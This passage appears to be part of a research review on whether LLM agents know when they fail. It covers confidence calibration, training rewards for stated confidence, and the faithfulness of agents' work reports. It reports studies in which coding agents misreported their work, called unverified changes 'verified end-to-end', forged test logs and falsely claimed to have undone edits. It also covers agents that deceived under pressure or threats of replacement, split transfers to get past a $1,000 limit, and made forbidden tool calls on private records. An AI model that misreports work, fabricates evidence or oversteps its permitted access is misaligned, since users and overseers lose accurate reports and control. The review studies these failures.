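| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with search and fell with code in every row. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in feedback. An interpreter gives clear signs of a mistake, such as syntax errors and crashes. A search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question, and the model may become more confident simply because it searched.

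This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Xuan and colleagues did not report whether confidence fell more when the model saw an error than when its code ran cleanly. The experiment also used different tasks for the two tools, so the difference between trivia and mathematics could explain part of the contrast. A fairer test would use the same questions for both tools.

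The small size of the effect also limits its value to users. Even in the best case, the model was about 87% confident in its wrong answers. Giving the model an interpreter without extra training made it less accurate on all three mathematics sets, by about 15 points on MATH-500, while its confidence in wrong answers fell by only 6 points. Lower confidence in wrong answers does not help users tell them from right ones if confidence in right answers falls equally.

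Fuller measures from the same paper are less favourable to the interpreter. On AIME 2024, an agent trained with the same method had an expected calibration error of 0.692 and an AUROC of 0.489, which is about chance level. On MATH-500, the figures were 0.151 and 0.622. The trained search agent had AUROCs of about 0.60 on both sets of factual questions. So the code agent was not clearly better than the search agent at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, although this comparison is also loose because the tasks differ.

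Averages may also hide how such a small model states confidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested small models, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on chains of arithmetic without tools. When the models had to state their confidence, their scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and error rates were similar at both ends. If the same happened in the pilot, an average confidence of 0.87 on wrong answers would mean that the model was certain of most of them and had almost no confidence in the rest.

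Other evidence on the two tools is mixed. *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) compared models that reasoned in text with models that wrote a program to compute the answer. Across five data sets and two families of models, writing programs gave better calibration in 75% of cases. But methods that produced less varied answers also tended to be better calibrated, so part of the gain may come from the uniformity of programs rather than from running them. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search helped with economic and sports questions but was often neutral or harmful for politics and science. It also cites research from 2025 in which search improved calibration on general questions, so search does not always make models overconfident.

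### What models learn from past failures

A model might estimate its chances of success more accurately if its context included the results of its earlier attempts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this by offering models a series of nine paid programming contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program passed all its tests. It gained a dollar for a success and lost a dollar for a failure. Everything stayed in the model's context for the next offer.

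Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that none had solved, in equal proportion, and ran 512 series. A model that accepted or declined everything would therefore break even on average. (They later adjusted the tasks slightly for two newer models.)

Some models took on much less work as failures accumulated. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half of the contracts, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts at almost the same rate and made almost no profit. But every model remained overconfident, with an average stated chance of success above 50%. Most became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do, and several of the smaller models became worse.

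Profits rose without much better discrimination, which can happen when a model becomes more cautious. Suppose a model faces 100 contracts, half of which it can fulfil, and gains a dollar for each success and loses a dollar for each failure. If it accepts them all, it breaks even. If it declines the 50 it is least sure of, and 35 of those would have failed, it accepts 35 successes and 15 failures and makes 20 dollars. Its ability to rank the contracts is the same in both cases, but it uses that ability only when it declines some of them.

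It is also reasonable for a model to remain somewhat overconfident after so few outcomes. Suppose a model starts with an estimated success rate of 90% and gives that estimate as much weight as nine successes in ten earlier tasks. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should fall to 13 out of 18, or 72%. A model that gave its initial 90% the weight of only two earlier tasks should fall further, to 58%, after the same eight outcomes.

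But the instructions gave the models more help than raw outcomes would. They said that some contracts were very challenging and that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence. An agent at work usually gets an error without this interpretation, but with more detail than the models in this experiment got, since they learned only that a program had failed at least one test. Because the models had to answer without reasoning first, the results may understate what reasoning models can learn from their failures.

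### Confidence during a coding task

Barkan and colleagues also tracked models' confidence during longer runs. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on the issues in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every call, which could be a shell command or Python code, the model estimated its chance of eventually resolving the issue. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates counted, not success at the task.

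A well-calibrated agent's average confidence across all tasks should stay the same as it works. If it will resolve 60% of the issues, its average estimate should be 60% after both the first tool call and the fiftieth. New information should raise its estimates for some tasks and lower them for others, so that the estimates spread apart.

Instead, average confidence rose for all the Claude Sonnet models, which were already overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved in the early steps and then fell below its starting level. They quickly became confident on the tasks they went on to solve, but their confidence also rose gradually on the tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models showed modest gains in discrimination during their runs. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

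Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to distinguish their successes from their failures when Barkan and colleagues asked them, after they submitted their work, how likely it was to be right. This suggests that some of the relevant information was in the context all along, and that the models used it when asked about finished work instead of work in progress.

Confidence instead fell as runs progressed in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026). A second copy of each model read the record of an unfinished run and estimated its chance of success. From a quarter to three-quarters of the way through a run, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. The actual success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%, so Claude went from overconfident to underconfident.

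Claude's growing doubt was no more useful than the Sonnet models' growing certainty, because it affected successful and failed runs alike. Average confidence in the two groups never differed by more than five percentage points. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 on the failed ones. The two studies used different models and tasks, and in one the agent judged its own work, while in the other a separate copy read a record of it. Any of these differences might explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other.

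A similar weakness appears outside coding. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) asked agents acting in physical or simulated surroundings to assess their own progress as they worked, and found them generally overconfident. Their confidence was more reliable when they judged their overall progress than when they judged what their last step had changed. Within a single run, Gemini's confidence distinguished correct from incorrect judgments at close to chance level. To learn from a failed command, an agent needs to know what its last step changed.

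### Judging a finished patch without running it

Kaddour and colleagues' main experiment was about finished work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose software issues need larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified, and asked for estimates at two further points. Before work began, a copy of the model explored the code and estimated the chance that the model would succeed. After the agent finished, another copy read the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a variant of this review, they told the copy to look for bugs before estimating.

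| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

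These judges could read files, search the code and inspect its history, but Kaddour and colleagues blocked them from running anything so that they could not see test results. The study therefore shows how badly models judge code by reading it, and does not test whether execution feedback would have made them more accurate. If anything, it strengthens the case for running the code, since two of the three models were about as overconfident after reading a finished patch as they had been before it was written.

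One example shows how a patch can mislead a reader. The task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the attempt, the judge gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as finding the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath the browser. After reading a patch that looked sensible, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. As with the wrong column name in the sales program, the fact that mattered was not in the text under review.

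Asking the models to look for bugs in patches reduced overconfidence in all three. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, since their confidence fell more on faulty patches (18 points for Gemini and 16 for Claude) than on correct ones (5 and 8). GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its confidence about equally on both, by 12 points on faulty patches and 11 on correct ones. A standard statistical correction of its original estimates gave far better calibration than the new instructions did.

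With only 100 tasks, however, chance could explain these differences, as Kaddour and colleagues acknowledge. Chance could also explain why estimates made before the attempt discriminated better than those made after it. Claude's AUROC was 0.64 before the attempt (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after reading the patch (0.42 to 0.67). The intervals mostly overlap, and both include 0.5. The overconfidence is much more certain, because gaps of 34 to 55 points after reading the patch are too large to be due to chance.

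### Training models to state their chances

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a correct answer with 1 and a wrong one with 0. A lucky guess then earns as much as a sound answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

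R = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 95%, it earns almost 1 when right but loses about 0.90 when wrong, and the average falls to 0.24. Damani and colleagues prove that stating the true chance always gives the highest average reward, and that a model that does so earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The proof depends on the penalty having an upper limit. A logarithmic penalty has no limit, so a model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

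They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Training on correctness alone produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the new reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the calibration error was 0.03, while AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69. On six other question sets, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 with the new reward. The model had no tools, so these gains did not come from execution feedback.

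Xuan and colleagues tried the same reward on agents with a search engine and ran into a problem. Under this reward, a model with honest confidence and a chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average. On a question where that chance is 10%, an honest attempt earns 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The model has almost no reason to try. Xuan and colleagues therefore proposed a margin-separated reward, which keeps a gap between correct and wrong answers:

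R = 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] if the answer is correct

R = −β₂ × *q*² if it is wrong

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, whatever the stated confidence. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much the stated confidence affects the reward. When both are 1, the formula is the Brier-based reward plus one point for a correct answer. The table compares the average rewards in that case.

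| The model's situation | Brier-based reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of being right, states 60% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| 60% chance of being right, states 95% | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 10% chance of being right, states 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately wrong, states 0% | 0 | 0 |

Reporting confidence honestly maximizes a model's expected reward only if the two weights, β₁ and β₂, are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 60% chance of being right would maximize its expected reward by stating 75% confidence.

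The results fit this reasoning. The small search agent trained on correctness was 43.1% accurate on NQ, with a calibration error of 0.528. With the Brier-based reward, the calibration error fell to 0.091, but accuracy fell to 22.3%. With the margin-separated reward, accuracy was 45.5% and the calibration error was 0.303. But a larger model with 7 billion parameters became slightly more accurate on NQ with the Brier-based reward, though less accurate on the other two sets of questions.

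Training helped the agent with a code interpreter too, but mostly by lowering its confidence. On AIME 2024, the margin-separated reward cut its calibration error from 0.692 to 0.573 and raised its AUROC from 0.489 to 0.548. On MATH-500, the calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057, while the AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.622 to 0.636.

All these rewards score confidence in a single answer. An agent needs to know, at each step, whether the whole attempt will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. The main reward for confidence was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the confidence at that step and *Y* is the eventual outcome (1 for success, 0 for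 failure). The model attempted each task six times in a training round, and the outcome of each attempt was the label for all its steps.

Calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara cautions that much of this drop came from the model learning its low success rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Assigning 5.7% confidence to every step would have produced almost no calibration error, but also no discrimination. Discrimination also improved, however, with AUROC in the first three steps rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. A model trained only to give its confidence in the right format reached 0.708.

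Hathidara then separated two abilities that this AUROC combines. Comparisons between different tasks measure whether an agent can tell which tasks are harder for it, and comparisons between attempts at the same task measure whether it can tell that its current attempt is going worse than another would. Feedback such as errors could help with both, but only feedback or the agent's own actions can distinguish two attempts at the same task.

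In ALFWorld, training mainly improved how well the model's confidence ranked different tasks. AUROC for this rose from 0.825 to between 0.848 and 0.897, though the increase was statistically clear for only one version of the reward. AUROC for separating successful from failed attempts at the same task was 0.606 before training and 0.585 to 0.661 after it, with no clear improvement. The model had learned to recognise the kinds of task it tends to fail, and much of the benefit was already present at the first step, before the simulation had responded to anything.

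In a second simulation, TextWorld, training did help the model distinguish between attempts at the same task. The gain in AUROC was 0.265 at the first step, 0.070 over the first three steps and zero over the whole attempt. The gain was largest before any feedback arrived and disappeared as feedback accumulated, so it probably didn't come from the model learning from its errors within the attempt.

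### Confidence before and after a test run

Across these studies, failures and warnings about failure lower confidence more reliably than they help a model tell good work from bad. The contract experiment made some models more cautious without making them much better at choosing, and the search for bugs lowered one model's confidence in every patch equally. Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that calibration improved between generations of models on one benchmark, but discrimination did not. More caution is useful if the model was overconfident, but a developer can get the same effect by adjusting the confidence scores.

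None of these experiments isolates what happens when an agent tests its finished work and sees it pass or fail, which is the case that matters most for the claim about tools. Barkan and colleagues come closest, because their models gave an estimate after every command, including any that ran tests. But the published analysis averages over all commands, so a failed test counts the same as a file listing. The effect of a test result could be large and useful but not show up in that average.

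Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, measured confidence before and after a user's complaint. Five Gemini models judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, then judged again after receiving an objection that named no failing case. Confidence fell by roughly the same amount whether the requirement was met or not, and the strongest models lost more confidence in the requirements that were met. The complaint contained no evidence about the code, so it could not have helped the models tell which requirements were met, and it should not have changed their confidence much. On 12.2% of the requirements that were met, the models changed their verdict and rejected correct work. This almost never happened when they had written down their assessment before reading the complaint and had a rule for when to stand by it.

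Bui also found that agents' confidence was more accurate for a single requirement than for a whole patch, in an experiment where they had already tested their work. The test results may explain this, but arithmetic alone could produce much of the difference. Suppose a patch has ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, and the agent always states 90% confidence. Its confidence in a single requirement is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. But the patch meets all ten requirements only 35% of the time, so stating 90% for the whole patch gives a Brier score of 0.53.

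Agents' beliefs are harder to observe than their behavior, but their behavior after a failed test suggests that they often discount the failure. In *FeatureArc*, Wang and colleagues found that when an agent's own final tests failed, the agent usually dismissed the result. It had first run the same test on the original code, to check whether the failure was there before its changes, in only 23 of 321 such cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined 300 requests that agents had got wrong. In at least 43 of them, a test that failed in the final grading had also failed the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output.

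## Do agents' words match what they did?

When an agent dismisses a failed test, the user may never learn of the failure unless the agent mentions it in its closing message. Many users read little else, because they hand over the work to avoid following every step. But they can check the message against the harness's record of the commands it ran and their results. If an agent claims to have run the tests, the record shows whether it did. When a text-only model claims to have double-checked a date, users have no comparable record to check.

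An unfaithful report is a claim an agent makes about its own actions or results that the record contradicts or does not support. It can be an honest mistake. An agent whose program has a hidden fault will usually call the program finished, because nothing in its context points to the fault. Other cases are harder to excuse, because the agent had the facts in its context and left them out or claimed the opposite.

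### What agents misreport

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations between developers and coding agents. They started from cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Bui found that models also give in to objections that contain no evidence, so an admission alone is weak evidence. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each claim with the record. They could not settle 56 of the 395 claims, and they sorted the other 339 into four categories with eleven subtypes.

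| Category | Claims | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 | Wrong quantities (11), actions (13) or check results (21) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10 |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | Evidence credited to the wrong source (3), object (13) or version (12) | The agent pushed a fix and reported the live service as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |
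| Overstated success | 235 | Unfinished work called complete (110), behaviour that fails under some conditions (71), partial results taken as proof that something works (56) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but it had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | Unproven causes (25), incorrect rules (17) | The agent blamed missing sound on one audio component, although no test had isolated it |

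(Some claims belong to more than one category, so the numbers add up to more than 339.)

Most of these reports had some basis in fact. The 225 tests did pass and the service was healthy, but neither fact established what the agent claimed. In another case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. These cases fit the argument that feedback improves only what it measures, and they add a further problem, which is that the user can't tell from the agent's message how little the check measured.

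An agent can also affect what its record contains. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the summary line of the output, which gave the number of files checked and indicated that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear even when the checker finds problems. Someone comparing the report with the filtered output would have found the claim unsupported but not contradicted.

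On average, sorting out a disputed claim took 4.3 further messages from the user, and the agent spent 12.7 minutes generating responses and running tools. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These times exclude the time users spent reading and checking between messages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The share was still 31% after Yang and colleagues removed the messages that first challenged a claim.

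### How common unfaithful reports are

Complaints can't show how often agents misreport their work, because users miss some false claims. Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and checked every claim they could. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%), and two or more in 100 of those. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the record or went beyond what the record established, but not merely because a test was missing. This strict standard covers small errors as well as false claims that the whole job was finished.

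In *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records and looked for claims that the records contradicted. They found such claims in six of the 42 reports on newly created agents and three of the 19 reports on improved ones. In all nine, the builder said the work was complete. They found no such claims in the reports where the builder admitted partial failure.

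If this pattern holds more widely, users can trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success. But nine reports are too few to be sure, and a builder that claims less also leaves fewer claims that could be contradicted. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a builder added features to an existing agent and delivered it, the modified agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One, meant to document the effects of software changes, declared its run complete even though four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every held-out case.

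Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a lower rate in Anthropic's own work. It covers 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. In 16, the model reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In another 41, it stated an unverified guess as fact, and in three it invented details. These figures are not comparable with the 37%, because Anthropic used Claude to search for clear problems or mistakes that a competent employee would not make, while Yang and colleagues checked reports claim by claim.

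One of the 16 cases involved a workflow for reporting revenue. The model ran several checks that did not require running the workflow, skipped the required run, and told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end". The workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. In another case, the model monitoring a new software release reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. Both agents could easily have found out the truth with their tools, but neither did so before making its claim.

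Some unfaithful reports are more serious. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of coding tools had reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Some failures could fall into more than one category. In 86, an agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53, it forged evidence, such as a fake test log, and in 50 it confidently presented a flawed or unverified solution as sound. In one case, a user told an agent to add new code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences.

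This collection consists of complaints, so it shows that such reports occur in ordinary use but not how often they occur. Al Hasan and Biswas also stress that their labels, including "deception", describe what the agents wrote, not what the agents intended.

### Using the record to check a report

Comparing an agent's report with the record can expose many of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report, compare each with the record, and look for problems in their four categories. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample, using their own judgments as the standard. They also gave the same model the same records with only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

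| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 60% | 79% |
| Detector | 87% | 91% |

These scores imply that about one in five claims were unfaithful. With the simple request, the model missed 40% of the unfaithful claims even though it had the whole record. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but its code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. The detector caught this error, which the model missed with the simple request.

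The test somewhat favoured the detector, because Yang and colleagues left out claims that the record could not settle. They also considered some of the detector's flags too strict. For example, it flagged an agent's claim that installing some packages had created a particular file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

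A user's question can also bring out facts that the agent left out of its report. When a user asked how six pending items had become fourteen, the agent listed the folder, recounted and corrected its notes. Asking about finished work also improved several models' confidence estimates in Barkan and colleagues' study. In both cases, the agent already had the information, or could get it with one command, but did not use it until asked.

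### Telling deception from error

An agent may give a false report because it misunderstood its results, or because it had the right information and misrepresented it. To separate these possibilities, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the relevant facts before judging what they reported. It also made some tools fail, always at the same point in the task and with an explicit error message. If an agent claims to have downloaded a file after receiving an error that the file does not exist, it had the information it needed to report the failure.

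The design rules out missing information, but the agent could still have misread the message, as the Gemini CLI agent seems to have done when it treated a failed command as a success. A language model judged each run for deception, which Xu and colleagues define as false or misleading statements or actions in pursuit of the agent's objectives. On a sample of 100, its verdicts matched the combined verdicts of human reviewers 97% of the time.

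The benchmark has 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. The neutral version contains routine instructions. The induced version has the same facts and tools but adds a reason or an opening to deceive:

- pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline may lead to the agent's replacement
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a review system that trusts whatever status the agent reports
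- a conflict, such as an instruction to preserve a conclusion that the evidence contradicts

The tasks fall into three groups. In tool-use tasks, the agent reports what its tools returned. In coding tasks, it might exploit the tests instead of solving the problem. In long tasks, it has to correct what it recorded or decided earlier as new facts arrive. The table shows how often agents deceived in the neutral and induced versions.

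| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 9.8% → 51.3% | 9.7% → 37.3% | 31.3% → 87.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |

The agents had the same facts in both versions, but changing the circumstances increased deception in every model and every group of tasks. Access to the facts was therefore not enough to make their reports truthful. Grok 4.5 had one of the lowest deception rates on neutral long tasks but the highest on induced ones, so a low neutral rate does not guarantee a low induced rate. The neutral rates are the better guide to routine work, although ordinary jobs also often involve deadlines and conflicting instructions.

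The evidence that tool-grounded feedback makes agents more truthful, not just better informed, is weak. Xu and colleagues suggest that induced deception was lowest in coding because tests can expose a gap between what an agent claims and what it did. But in the neutral versions, the average rates for coding and tool use were almost identical. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 deceived more often in coding than in tool use, with and without an inducement. The two groups also measure different behaviour, since an agent can exploit a test without making a false statement about what a tool returned.

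Claude Opus 5 deceived less often when Xu and colleagues gave it four inducements instead of one. With only an incentive, it deceived in 58.7% of runs and openly refused in 24.2%. With all four inducements, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. Xu and colleagues think the combination made the invitation to deceive more obvious, which prompted the model to refuse. They tested this with one model and added the inducements in one order, so other combinations might work differently.

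### Whether newer models report failures more honestly

Anthropic tests whether its models report failures that are already in the record. It gives a model the transcript of a coding session with clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. It then asks the model to summarise its work, as a status report or as a description for reviewers. Some requests are neutral, while others praise the work first. The model fails the test if it does not mention the failures without being prompted.

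Anthropic reports that previous Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8 but much better than every other version tested. The website Digital Applied (2026) analyzed the system card and gives the rates as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

Such a large drop is good evidence that developers can improve how models report failures, even if the models fail just as often. Every model summarised the same kind of finished transcript, so a more capable model could not score better by completing more of the work, though it might have been better at spotting the failures.

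The rates don't measure how often models mislead users in practice. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had misled the user in its summary, which makes the test harder than ordinary work. That choice could also make older models look worse if the transcripts came from models like them. Anthropic warns of this effect in another test, which it built from cases Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong. But the transcripts were shorter than real sessions with similar failures, and the models were summarising work they had not done. Anthropic expects the ranking of models to carry over to real use.

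The test also covers only failures that are visible in the transcript. In the revenue case, the model had no failure to mention when it wrote its report, because it had skipped the run that would have produced one. The released model did well on the summary test, but the nearly final version that Anthropic used in its 886 everyday tasks still made claims like the one in the revenue case.

Other tests in the same system card show smaller lapses. Anthropic asked models to analyse data with code that contained an obvious flaw, such as counting missing ages as zero. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed every flaw, but Mythos 5 was more likely to describe one as a deliberate convention than as a mistake. In one example, Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change, while Mythos 5 kept the zeros and mentioned that they lowered the average.

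Another test had models solve problems on Anthropic's own computer systems, where answers could leak through material the models were not supposed to use. Most models that had seen a leaked answer admitted it when asked directly, but only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 reported leaks without being told to. Even when told to, Mythos 5 failed to report a leak in about a quarter of the runs where it had seen one. When the instructions described using leaked answers as cheating, all the Claude models became less likely to mention that they had used them, so a rule against an action can evidently also discourage a model from reporting it.

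It is unclear whether the improvement has continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, does not list the coding-summary test among its honesty evaluations. It reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invented facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall.

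Yang and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised. This is consistent with Anthropic's results, because false reports can become rarer and still make up a larger share of problems if other mistakes decline faster. Users who give agents longer tasks also have more claims to dispute.

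### Rules kept in text and broken in action

A model may also describe a rule correctly in a chat and break it when it has tools. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with simulated bank transfers. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around it. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received the same requests and rules with and without a transfer tool.

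| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transfer | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Transfer that requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Request that claims administrative authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

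In one example, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, it refused and cited the $1,000 limit. With tools, it said it would make two separate transfers and sent $1,000 twice. The rule was in its context both times, and the refusal shows that the model could apply it, so ignorance of the rule does not explain the difference.

Yu and colleagues' text-only and tool-using figures count different things, so comparing them gives only indirect support for the conclusion that access to tools causes models to break safety rules. A model without tools can't transfer money, so it breaks the rules only if it gives advice that violates them. A model with tools breaks them if it attempts or completes a prohibited transfer. Researchers could make the figures more comparable by having the text-only model write out the exact transfer order it would submit, then checking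 the amount in both settings.

The results also varied too much between requests for one explanation to fit them all. Mistral followed the rules on every ordinary transfer with tools, and it followed them equally often in emergencies with or without tools. Llama broke the rules far less often in emergencies than on ordinary transfers, although emergencies should put more pressure on it to act. The models are also small or older, and the experiment covers only one kind of task. Still, it gives good reason not to treat a correct refusal in a chat as proof that the same model will follow the rule when it can act.

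Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for the same mismatch within single runs. They tested six models in simulated jobs in six fields, including medicine, finance and law, where some tools gave access to sensitive records. They counted a run as a gap between text and action if the model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and revealed no personal data.

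In 13,533 of the 17,420 runs, the request was improper and usually worded to get round the model's safeguards, so the rates for these runs don't describe ordinary work. With neutral instructions, gaps occurred in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs and in 2% to 8% of the other models' runs. A reminder to check that each action was authorised reduced the gaps for most models, but 219 remained in about 4,500 runs. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2's final message was a refusal in 266 runs, and it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 (79%) of those. The equivalent rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

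Some of these gaps are less contradictory than they seem, because models make tool calls before they write the final message. A model may open a patient's record, find that it contains private data and then decline to pass it on. The user receives nothing improper, but the model was not allowed to open the record. Cartagena and Teixeira also noticed that some models reported success on tasks after the surrounding software had blocked the necessary calls, though they did not measure how often this happened.

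A model with a low rate of gaps can still be unsafe, because a gap only occurs when the model refuses and its actions contradict the refusal. With neutral instructions, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call and revealed personal data in its message in 46% of runs, more than twice its rate of gaps. These runs weren't gaps, since the message and the call both broke the rules.

The remaining 3,887 runs involved legitimate requests, and 3.8% of them included a forbidden call. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, DeepSeek had to check a single setting. It found the value, then requested the entire configuration, which could have included passwords. Cartagena and Teixeira treat these forbidden calls as false alarms when they estimate their measure's error, but in this run the agent really did take more access than the job required.

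### How much depends on how often models use tools

Models differ in how often they call tools, and a run without a tool call can't include a forbidden one. In runs with neutral instructions and improper requests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls 80% of the time, while the other five models did so 21% to 33% of the time. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden call ranged only from 11% to 24% across the six models.

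The overall rate combines two parts:

P(no forbidden call) = P(no tool call) + P(some tool call) × P(no forbidden call, given some tool call)

Claude's 80% consists of the 74% of runs in which it used no tools, plus about 23% of the remaining 26%. DeepSeek's figure is 7% plus about 14% of the remaining 93%, for a total of roughly 21%. If Claude had skipped tools as rarely as DeepSeek did, and its rate in runs with tools had stayed at 23%, its overall rate would have been about 29%. By this calculation, about 51 of the 59 points between the two models reflect how often they used tools.

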